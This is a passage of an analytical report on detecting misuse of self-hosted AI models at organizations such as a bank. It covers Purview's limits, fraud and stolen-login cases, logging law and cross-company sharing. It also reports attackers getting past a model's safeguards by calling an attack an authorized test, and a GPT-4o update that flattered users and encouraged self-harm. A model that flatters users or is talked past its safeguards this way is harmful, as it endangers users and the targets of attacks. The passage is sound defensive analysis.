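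In *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT*, McDowell warns companies not to assume that the controls for Microsoft's assistants also apply to other products. For instance, a connector that copies a conversation after it happens can't block a prompt.

For a self-hosted model, the application must use Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, and the bank's developers must connect the application to Purview's software kit. The bank must also turn on pay-as-you-go billing. A Microsoft notice about collecting data from this type of application lists two more requirements, an Azure subscription and an E5 license, which is one of the company's more expensive business plans.

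On paper, the coverage then looks complete. For applications that use Entra, Microsoft marks all eleven of Purview's functions as supported, one more than it marks for Foundry. Anyone judging another organization's controls should look behind the check marks, because the conditions matter more:

- DLP can block a prompt only if it contains a type of sensitive information, such as a card number. An administrator has to set this up for each application, and the application's developers have to write the code that enforces the block.
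- Insider-risk scoring, communication review, legal search and retention can use prompts and responses only if an administrator has created a policy to collect them.
- Purview covers only the applications that developers have connected. A coding assistant or a script that calls the bank's gateway directly is invisible to it, unless the bank builds the connection into the gateway.

Purview also stores the prompts and responses it collects in each user's mailbox, which for most customers is in Microsoft's cloud. A bank that self-hosted to keep its prompts on its own machines would regain some record-keeping by using Purview, but it would also be sending Microsoft a copy of those prompts.

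The browser tools probably don't help. They look for visits to websites that Microsoft's catalog lists as generative AI, and a chat page on the bank's internal network is unlikely to be in the catalog.

#### How Purview scores a person

Microsoft's *Insider risk management policy templates* lists eleven ready-made policies. Most start scoring an employee only after a triggering event, such as a resignation date from the personnel system or a serious data loss prevention alert. Without one, these policies do not score the employee's activity unless an administrator adds that person by hand. An employee who has never resigned, leaked data or had a bad review could therefore use the bank's model for fraud without being scored.

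The settings also have to match across tools. If the bank applies its DLP rule only to the sales team but its insider-risk policy to everyone, the policy receives DLP alerts only about the sales team. The policy also uses only high-severity DLP alerts.

The most relevant template, "Risky AI usage," mainly covers visits to AI websites and sensitive information in Microsoft's own assistants, and a Microsoft notice adds ChatGPT Enterprise. Elsewhere, Microsoft recommends the template for applications that use Entra and lists attempts to manipulate a model through its prompt among its signals. An employee who tries to get around a self-hosted model's refusals might therefore trigger it. The bank can test this by sending such a prompt itself.

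Only one of the eleven templates, the one for patient records, mainly covers harm to people outside the organization. It detects hospital staff who open or export records without permission, so even that harm involves the organization's own data.

### Four cases at the example bank

Suppose the bank connects its self-hosted chat application to Purview, turns on prompt collection, and sends its sign-in records to security event monitoring, but has no guard model.

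#### An employee pastes customer data into a prompt

Suppose a bank employee pastes 200 customers' names and account numbers into the chat window and asks for a letter to each. Data loss prevention (DLP) software would flag the account numbers and could block the prompt before it reached the model. An API provider would do nothing, because banks routinely send customer data to contractors, and the provider would be the outside company receiving it.

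However, the rule may now be wrong, because the bank probably wrote it to keep customer data away from outside companies, and the self-hosted model belongs to the bank. If a fifth of all requests contained an account number, an unchanged rule would match 20,000 requests a day, or four for each employee. If the bank had set the rule's alerts to high severity, they could also start insider-risk scoring for most of its staff. Microsoft warns against giving too many rules that setting, because the extra alerts make it harder for analysts to judge the important ones.

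A better rule would check the bank's access records to see whether this employee may use these customers' data.

#### An employee builds a fraud scheme

A bank employee could use a self-hosted model to write text messages that appear to come from a rival bank, and then to copy the rival's login page. The messages are polite and contain no secrets, so neither DLP nor communication review has anything to flag. No triggering event has drawn attention to the employee. The audit log records all of the requests, but nobody has a reason to read it until the rival bank complains.

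A provider with default logging might have recognized the login page and emailed the bank about repeated attempts, though it could still have missed the text messages.

The tools are more likely to catch the scam if the employee targets the bank's own customers, because the employee needs their phone numbers to send the messages. Exporting 3,000 numbers from the customer database could set off a high-severity DLP alert, which would start insider-risk scoring. An analyst who opened the case could then read the employee's prompts and find the scam. Fraud against another bank's customers doesn't require this export, so it might not set off the alert.

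#### A stolen login is used to write malware

Suppose a criminal buys a bank employee's password and uses the bank's model to write malware. Security event monitoring is the compliance tool most likely to raise an alert, because the criminal signs in from an unfamiliar device or country. But it checks the sign-in and not the prompt, so it would raise the same alert if the criminal asked for a recipe.

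If the bank had used an API, the provider couldn't have seen the strange sign-in, but its cybersecurity classifiers would have had a good chance of recognizing the malware. When the bank hosts the model itself, it can still see the sign-in, but nobody runs the provider's checks for malware.

That half matters most when the criminal controls the employee's own laptop, because the device and location then look normal. The laptop's security software might detect the intrusion, but Purview's template for security violations would add such alerts to the employee's risk score. The prompts would also carry the employee's staff number, so an investigator might suspect the employee instead of the criminal.

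#### A user spreads a harmful project over six weeks

An employee could use a self-hosted model to set up a fake investment firm through a series of small requests. The employee might ask for a website template in the first week, and later for a chart of steady returns, a friendly reply to a nervous investor and a notice explaining why withdrawals are late. Bank staff produce all of these for honest reasons.

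None of the bank's tools would raise an alert. Insider-risk scoring adds up signals over time, but only from events that already look risky, and there are none here. A provider could search for the pattern if it kept text for 30 days, but not under ordinary zero data retention.

If the bank keeps prompts for three years, an investigator could later reconstruct the whole project, which a 30-day log would not allow. But no one searches those prompts before a victim complains.

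Banks already do this kind of searching on trades. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, criticizes firms whose checks for market manipulation ignore patterns over several days or across customers. Compliance departments could adapt the methods they use on trades to prompts.

### What laws and standards require

The law could close this gap by requiring organizations to look for such misuse. But the main laws and standards on AI logging mostly require organizations to keep records, and several are voluntary or don't yet apply.

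#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that assesses people for credit or jobs, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chat assistant that summarizes contracts is probably not high-risk, but the bank's self-hosted model would be if the bank used it to score loan applicants.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out the main requirement, that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people identify when the system creates a risk or has changed substantially, and help them monitor how it works. The Act puts this duty on the system's provider, which includes an organization that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan scorer on downloaded weights would therefore probably have to build the logging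 itself, where it might once have bought a system with logging included.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets out duties for organizations that use high-risk systems. They must monitor the system according to its instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. They must also tell the provider and the authorities if using the system as instructed may create a risk. This last duty fits the case of a loan officer who follows the manual and finds that the system rejects too many older applicants, but not that of an employee who uses the system for fraud, because that isn't using it as instructed. The duty to report incidents might apply if the fraud caused serious harm, but only after the harm had occurred.

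If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank meets the Act's monitoring duty by following those rules.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first amendments to the Act took effect on July 27. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, one of those standards had appeared and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament updates as the law changes.

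A type of high-risk system already in lawful use before the new date doesn't have to comply until someone significantly changes its design. A loan scorer that the bank launches in early 2027 could therefore run for years without these duties.

The Act may affect the bank's monitoring software sooner than its chat model. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behavior, which could cover some insider-risk scoring. If so, the bank would have to tell its staff and their representatives before using it.

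#### Financial record-keeping

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires American brokers to keep the business communications they send and receive, usually for at least three years. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether the rule covers prompts and responses. Diamond and Sheridan set out the arguments on both sides in *AI Prompts and Responses*.

One argument against keeping prompts is that they resemble search queries or spreadsheet commands, which firms don't treat as communications. Another is that the rule covers only communications about the firm's "business as such," which may not include a question about an internal procedure. The argument for keeping them is that an exchange with a chatbot looks like a conversation and may show regulators how a firm reached a decision. FINRA already treats chatbot messages to the public as the firm's own communications.

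One argument for keeping prompts depends on who runs the model. A prompt to a commercial service goes to a company whose employees may read it, so it could count as an indirect communication with them. When a bank runs the model itself, no outside company receives the prompt, so this argument no longer applies. The other arguments still do, so self-hosting only slightly weakens the case for keeping prompts.

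Diamond and Sheridan think large fines are unlikely under the SEC's current leadership but advise cautious firms to keep the text. Saurack (2026) reports in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* that firms are moving toward keeping it without waiting for a rule. If the example bank has an American brokerage, its lawyers may therefore insist on a full log whatever its security team wants.

FINRA comes closer to asking firms to look at how their models are used. It suggests that they consider monitoring prompts and responses, storing logs and recording which model version they used, to check that the system works as expected and complies with the rules. Because the suggestion concerns firms' duties under securities law, following it might lead a broker to find misleading advice to clients, but probably not a fake login page for another bank.

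The same report shows what a duty to look for misuse would involve. Brokers must monitor trading for manipulation, which mostly harms other investors. FINRA faults firms that set thresholds badly, review alerts late, assign too few staff or keep no record of what reviewers found. Nobody applies comparable requirements to monitoring prompts.

#### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that it complies. The standard's controls include recording event logs and monitoring systems in use. An organization chooses controls based on its own risk assessment and has to justify leaving any out. If the bank never listed outward misuse as a risk, an auditor could certify the bank even if no one had looked for such misuse. Someone judging the bank should therefore ask for the risk assessment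 along with the certificate.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary and has no certificate. It recommends that organizations monitor their systems after launch. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI comes closest to covering outward misuse, because the risks it lists include help with cyberattacks and the creation of abusive sexual images. The law firm Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* describes a similar framework for financial firms, from a partnership backed by the US Treasury.

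| Source of the duty | Status in December 2026 | Records | Looking for outward misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required, for at least six months | Not required; monitoring concerns how the system works |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | In force, but unsettled for prompts | Required for business communications, usually for three years | Not required |
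| FINRA's suggestions on AI | Optional | Suggested | Only for compliance with securities rules |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | A listed control | Only if the organization's own risk assessment calls for it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended in general terms |

A bank could follow everything in this table, keep a complete record of the fake investment firm, and break no logging rule if nobody read that record. Under general law, a court could still find the bank negligent. Rules against money laundering also require the bank to report suspicious payments, which might expose the scam when the victims' money arrived.

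### The argument over substitution

The best argument for compliance tools is that they hold far more information about the employee than a provider does. The bank can use them to connect a prompt to an employee's laptop, resignation letter and trading account. If it learns of a scheme, it can act the same day. The tools are much better than a provider's monitoring for internal breaches, and they also do better on the sign-in part of the stolen-login case.

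Knowing who the user is helps only if something flags the request, and in two of the four cases nothing does. This gap is more a design choice than a technical limit, because companies buy these products to protect themselves. Microsoft could add a template for fraud against outsiders, and a bank can write some rules itself. A keyword rule for "password" and the rival's name would catch a careless employee, but it would also flag many legitimate fraud warnings.

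The harder problem is that an organization may not want to discover misuse by its own staff. If a bank finds that an employee has defrauded a rival's customers, it may face lawsuits, regulatory action and bad press. If it never looks, the victims may never connect the fraud to the bank. A model provider has commercial reasons to keep good customers, but it usually doesn't employ the wrongdoer.

Banks have large departments that monitor for some harms to outsiders, including money laundering and market manipulation, largely because the law requires it and penalizes failure. Even so, FINRA finds firms that leave alerts unreviewed. A bank with no legal duty to monitor prompts would probably do less, unless its managers had their own reasons to care. One reason might be that a bank that kept three years of prompts could find it hard to explain in court why nobody had read them.

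Some of the largest banks have accepted provider detection in addition to their own tools, which is weak evidence that they thought those tools inadequate. Help Net Security reports that security chiefs from eight members of an industry group that includes Goldman Sachs and Citi spent months working out with Anthropic the terms for using its strongest models. They settled on the system in which the bank holds the logs and Anthropic runs the detection, though these banks surely own every kind of tool described here. The evidence is weak because Anthropic's earlier terms would have let it keep the logs itself, which left the banks little choice. Their agreement does show that they found provider detection acceptable.

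Compliance tools can therefore replace the little that provider monitoring did to detect internal breaches. They are a poor replacement for detecting outward misuse, the main purpose of provider monitoring.

### What the bank would have to add

The tools still give the bank a good start, because they already supply much of what surrounds detection.

| Function | What compliance tools provide | What the bank would have to add |
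|---|---|---|
| Screening each request | A check for sensitive data | A guard model with a policy on outward misuse |
| Keeping a record | Prompts and responses from connected applications, searchable and kept for years | Agents' tool calls, a fingerprint of the weights, and the applications nobody has connected |
| Linking one user's sessions | A verified identity, and a score built from risky events | A review of each person's requests over weeks |
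| Comparing accounts and customers | Comparison among the bank's own staff | Evidence from other organizations, which the bank can't produce alone |
| Human investigation | Analysts, case files and legal search | People who can recognize fraud kits and malware, and a reviewer outside the employee's department |
| Enforcement and warnings | Power to suspend or dismiss staff | A procedure for telling victims, the police and other companies |

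The cheapest improvement is probably to connect the guard model to the tools the bank already has. Microsoft Purview's insider-risk software accepts signals from other companies' products. If the bank sent it the guard's alerts, a request for a fake login page might provide the missing trigger, and the analyst reviewing the alert would see it beside the employee's downloads and sign-ins. Purview can also automatically restrict an employee's access as their risk score rises. The bank should use that feature carefully, because most guard alerts will be false and a fraud analyst who did nothing wrong could lose access to systems the job requires.

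The bank also has to assign someone to look for misuse that harms people outside the bank. Data-protection staff look for leaks, trading supervisors review trades, and the security team looks for intruders. None of them is responsible for catching an employee who uses the bank's model to defraud strangers, so an alert about that employee could pass between teams until someone closes it.

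## What one organization cannot replace

Someone the bank assigned to that job would still see only the bank's own traffic. The bank also can't pay to reproduce the parts of a provider's monitoring that depend on serving many customers or on being a separate company that can refuse service to any of them.

### One fraudster, ten organizations

Suppose a fraudster collects the parts of a fake bank website from the public chatbots of ten companies, sending one request to each. Every company hosts its own model, with a guard that flags half of such requests. To keep false alerts manageable, each company investigates a visitor only after three flags in a day. Each company sees one request, so none investigates. Someone who saw all ten requests, and knew that they came from one person, would have about a 95% chance of getting at least three flags.

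Each company could instead investigate after a single flag. But if its chatbot received as many requests as the bank's staff send, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean investigating about 100 innocent people a day. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which covers credit card fraud and similar schemes on large online platforms, describes the same trade-off. Rules that judge one transaction at a time are weak signals, and they raise many false alarms without information that connects accounts.

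A provider that served all ten chatbots would receive all ten requests, but it would still have to link them. They would arrive from the ten companies' servers, so the provider would not see the fraudster's IP address unless the companies passed it on. Without it, the provider would have to rely on similarities in the text, and a careful fraudster would vary the wording. *Magnet* (2026) tracks how one user assembles something harmful over separate sessions, but only under a single user ID, and it leaves attackers who use several accounts to future work. Linking the requests becomes even less likely if some of the companies have zero data retention or use different providers.

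Stolen API keys are easier to link, because the thief connects directly to the provider and a single address using ten customers' keys stands out. Those ten companies lose a real chance of detection when they self-host, but nobody has published how often providers make such links.

### Bans, shutdowns and warnings

A provider that bans a scam ring can look for the same payment cards and addresses when the ring opens new accounts. Competitors may also tell it about people they have banned, which is how Anthropic found the influence operation in Kenya. The bank can dismiss the employee who copied the login page, but if the next employer also hosts its own model, its security team starts with no record of the employee's behavior and may never learn why the employee left.

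A provider can sometimes see a campaign from the attacker's side. If one account asks for fake login pages for six banks, the provider can see all six names and warn the banks. If the attacker runs a model on a private server, each bank sees only the messages that reach its own customers, and the banks have to share information to learn that they have the same attacker.

The developer of an open-weight model can't shut it down either. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

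Providers also publish reports on the misuse they find. A bank that hosts its own model would probably not, because it would have to admit that its own staff or systems had helped a criminal, so other companies would learn nothing from the case.

### When the organization is the misuser

All of this assumes that the organization wants to stop misuse. A company that sells spyware to oppressive governments, or a state office that runs fake social media accounts, causes harm as its ordinary business. Either could install every control the bank has, and each one would serve the people giving the orders. Managers could use the log to see which operators work fastest. They could use the guard model to find out which messages other companies' filters would probably flag, and have them rewritten.

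At an honest organization such as the bank, a separate team can catch an administrator who turns off the guard, because somebody there would object to the fraud. At the spyware vendor, the auditor, the security team and the administrator all work for the person who ordered the spyware. A legal duty to keep logs changes little, since the vendor could keep perfect records and show them to nobody. If the vendor's customer is the government, the regulator may not want to inspect them.

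An API provider might not catch an organization that misuses its models, but the organization doesn't control the provider. It would have to disguise its purpose, work around refusals and risk losing its account in the middle of a project. Those obstacles disappear once the work moves to a local model, as it did with the surveillance system in Mali.

Police, courts and the outside companies that an organization depends on can still act against misuse. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group that ran a scanning platform and a network of relays from 2018 until June 2026. It worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind both tools, including those to which the scanner's machines reported. The seizure shows that outsiders can disrupt an organization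 they can't inspect, although the group had already been operating for eight years. Lee describes the scanner as the work of human engineers. A self-hosted language model would have been harder to stop by seizing domains, because it needs none and can keep writing code after the attack tools go offline.

### Who hears about misuse

When an honest organization does find misuse, the law rarely requires it to tell anyone outside.

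The clearest exception in US law is child sexual abuse material. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a "provider" with actual knowledge of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and enticement, which text conversations could reveal. A provider that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $600,000 the first time and $850,000 after that, with higher limits for services with at least 100 million monthly users. The law does not require providers to search, as Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* explains, so a company that never looks has nothing to report.

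Whether this duty applies to a bank's internal model depends on the word "provider," which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* limits to providers of two kinds of service. One is a remote computing service, which *18 U.S.C. § 2711* defines as offering storage or processing "to the public," so a model that only staff can use doesn't fit. The other is an electronic communication service, which lets its users send or receive electronic messages, and its definition does not mention the public.

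Under its older title, *Reporting requirements of electronic communication service providers and remote computing service providers*, the reporting law applied only to companies that offered either kind of service to the public. The *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* rewrote the duty around the word "provider." A lawyer could now argue that an internal chat window is an electronic communication service, but the argument is weak if an employee who types to a model isn't sending a message to anyone.

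The bank's public chatbot is a stronger candidate. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* suggests that generative AI chat platforms may well meet both definitions. Stanford CIS (2026), a law school research center, describes a government warrant application to OpenAI under the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law that uses the same two definitions. The center treats the application as a concession that the act covers AI companies, but acknowledges that the agent who applied may not have consulted headquarters. The bank can report to NCMEC voluntarily whether or not it has a duty to.

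Storing such material creates legal risk. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that possessing it is an offense in England and Wales. A British bank whose log keeps uploaded images therefore needs legal advice before analysts copy or forward anything.

For most other misuse, the reporting duties that concern AI models fall on their developers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. But a developer can't report a fraud on the bank's server without knowing about it. The bank would become a "provider" only if it changed the model enough to significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training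 it further on the bank's own contracts probably wouldn't do that.

#### Voluntary sharing

The largest American developers warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Update*, members exchange information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, about threats to their models, and about dangerous capabilities. The forum planned to try sharing this information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so a bank would not be among the first to receive it.

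Even as a member, the bank might learn little about ordinary criminals. The agreement concerns attacks on models and large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, so a list of people banned for romance scams may fall outside it. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the forum to share information about Chinese competitors copying their models, which threatens all three companies' business.

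Legal uncertainty also discourages sharing. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the forum's director, calls for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share, and on when information given to the government could become public. It also recommends building on existing channels, including the industry centers through which companies exchange warnings about hackers. American financial firms have such a center, and it is probably the bank's best replacement for the warnings a provider would send. The bank could send the center the address of a fake website or the text of a scam message without naming the employee.

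Computer security has emergency response teams, which receive reports of software flaws and pass them to whoever can fix them. Mai and colleagues found no equivalent for misuse of generative AI as a whole. They add that such a body would have trouble with services built for abuse, because the owners would use a warning to avoid detection.

| What the bank finds | Whom it has to tell | Whom else it could tell |
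|---|---|---|
| A child abuse image uploaded to its public chatbot | Probably NCMEC, in the US | The police |
| The same image in the staff chat window | Unclear in the US | NCMEC and the police |
| An employee's copy of a rival's login page | Nobody, under rules specific to AI | The rival, the police and the industry's sharing center |
| A prompt that defeats the model's refusals | Nobody | The developers of the model and the guard |
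| A thief who has read customer data through the model | The data-protection regulator, in the EU and Britain | The police and the industry's sharing center |

### Watching from outside

Researchers have also proposed ways to learn about misuse of open-weight models without seeing the prompts. Tse and colleagues review several of them in a November 2026 framework, a joint project of the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.ai. They conclude that these techniques "do not close the visibility gap," though they can reveal kinds of misuse that developers should prepare for. This conclusion is more credible because Z.ai profits from the spread of its models and had reason to be more optimistic.

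**Public copies of a model.** People who alter an open-weight model often upload their version to a platform such as Hugging Face, which records downloads and the original model the uploader names. Mai and colleagues cite a study that used such records to identify 35,000 add-ons that can make sexual images of people without their consent. But uploaders can enter false information, and platforms lose track of a model when it moves to a private forum. Tse and colleagues add that a model's usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

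Checking the models themselves would be more reliable, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping how the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. Even a complete map would show only which dangerous versions exist, not what people do with them.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a model leaves in its text or images, and a fingerprint is a trait that identifies the model or models derived from it. Anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove these markers, and tests can miss a marker or report one that isn't there.

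A working watermark could still help after a crime. In an example from Mai and colleagues, police find a watermarked image on a seized device. The mark shows which model produced the image, which can help police decide whether the suspect made it or downloaded it. But it can't identify the user, because every copy of the model may leave the same mark. Tse and colleagues conclude that methods for tracing models make anonymous misuse more expensive. These methods are also rare. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language model families, or in those of the image and video models they checked, though some developers may use them without reporting it.

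Abuse of similar models behind an API is evidence of how people might abuse open-weight models. If criminals ask ChatGPT for romance scam scripts, they probably ask open-weight models for them too. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of inference, and the bank could use providers' published cases to write test requests for its own guard. The method is weakest for requests that closed models refuse, because the people making them are the most likely to have moved elsewhere.

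A developer can get a closer comparison by selling access to a new model before publishing its weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which went first to selected security partners for testing, then to API users, and only then was released with full weights. While a model is available only through the API, the developer can see how people try to abuse it, but these users know they may be watched.

Tse and colleagues describe hosting platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining places to check customers' identities and monitor use. A hosted open-weight service can do both. A cloud company that only rents out servers normally knows who pays and how hard the GPUs are working, but a scam operation and a hospital might have the same GPU usage.

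Identity checks could still exclude some known criminals, particularly from the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and modifying the models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Some of those actors will rent the computers, but others, such as intelligence services, can afford their own.

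**Research on attackers' infrastructure.** Security companies can also find misuse by investigating attacks. Lee describes an operation in July 2026 against Taiwan's government, in which a tool running up to eight AI agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorized test. The Israeli company Dream reconstructed the operation but could not determine which model the attackers had used.

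Another company, TeamT5, did link models to attackers. It observed that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open-weight models. Lee complains that the makers of Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products, so researchers have no provider's records to check such findings against.

Threat research is the only one of these substitutes that doesn't depend on the cooperation of the misuser or any company that serves it. Its main weakness is that it usually comes late, because researchers usually need an attack to examine. It also works better for hacking than for fraud, since a scam message leaves less evidence than an intrusion does.

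| Substitute | Bank employee who copies a login page | Spyware vendor with its own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking public copies | No help | Shows which altered models the vendor could have downloaded |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Might confirm that the bank's type of model wrote the page | Might identify the model, if a victim keeps a sample |
| Abuse of similar models | Tells the bank what to test for | Tells potential victims what to expect |
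| Cloud and hosting companies | No help if the bank owns its servers | No help |
| Infrastructure research | May find the fake site, and perhaps the person who registered it | May expose the vendor's attacks after they start |

### Privacy objections

More outside monitoring would weaken the privacy that leads many organizations to self-host and that Tse and colleagues count among the benefits of open weights. If the law required cloud companies to read the prompts on rented servers, an outsider would again be reading the bank's takeover papers. The spyware vendor would buy its own servers, so the rule would mostly expose honest organizations.

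Sharing between organizations raises a similar problem. In *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), 10 of 29 merchants and platform workers said that privacy rules obstruct fraud databases shared between platforms. One of them said that even where customers must register under their real names, it is hard to link accounts to a person who keeps changing devices and networks. A shared database would therefore need to collect a lot of information about everyone to catch people who try to hide.

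US law could also restrict the sharing of prompts. Colorado Lawyer explains that the Stored Communications Act prohibits a remote computing service from knowingly disclosing the contents of communications it holds. The act has exceptions, including one for reports to NCMEC. But if the act covers the bank's public chatbot, the bank couldn't freely send visitors' conversations to nine other companies.

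The privacy objection is strongest against sharing whole conversations and much weaker against sharing a few facts about confirmed misuse. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports that participants who work on online safety wanted platforms to exchange warning signs in real time, and for scams they wanted banks, telephone companies and police to take part. One participant in the refund study suggested using a shared database to settle clear cases automatically, such as a photograph copied from the web, and leaving doubtful ones to human reviewers.

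The ten companies in the example could do something similar by sharing a digital fingerprint of any page or file that an analyst has confirmed as fraudulent. This would catch a fraudster who reuses a finished page, but not one who sends each company a single harmless-looking request, because the analysts would have no confirmed fraud to share.
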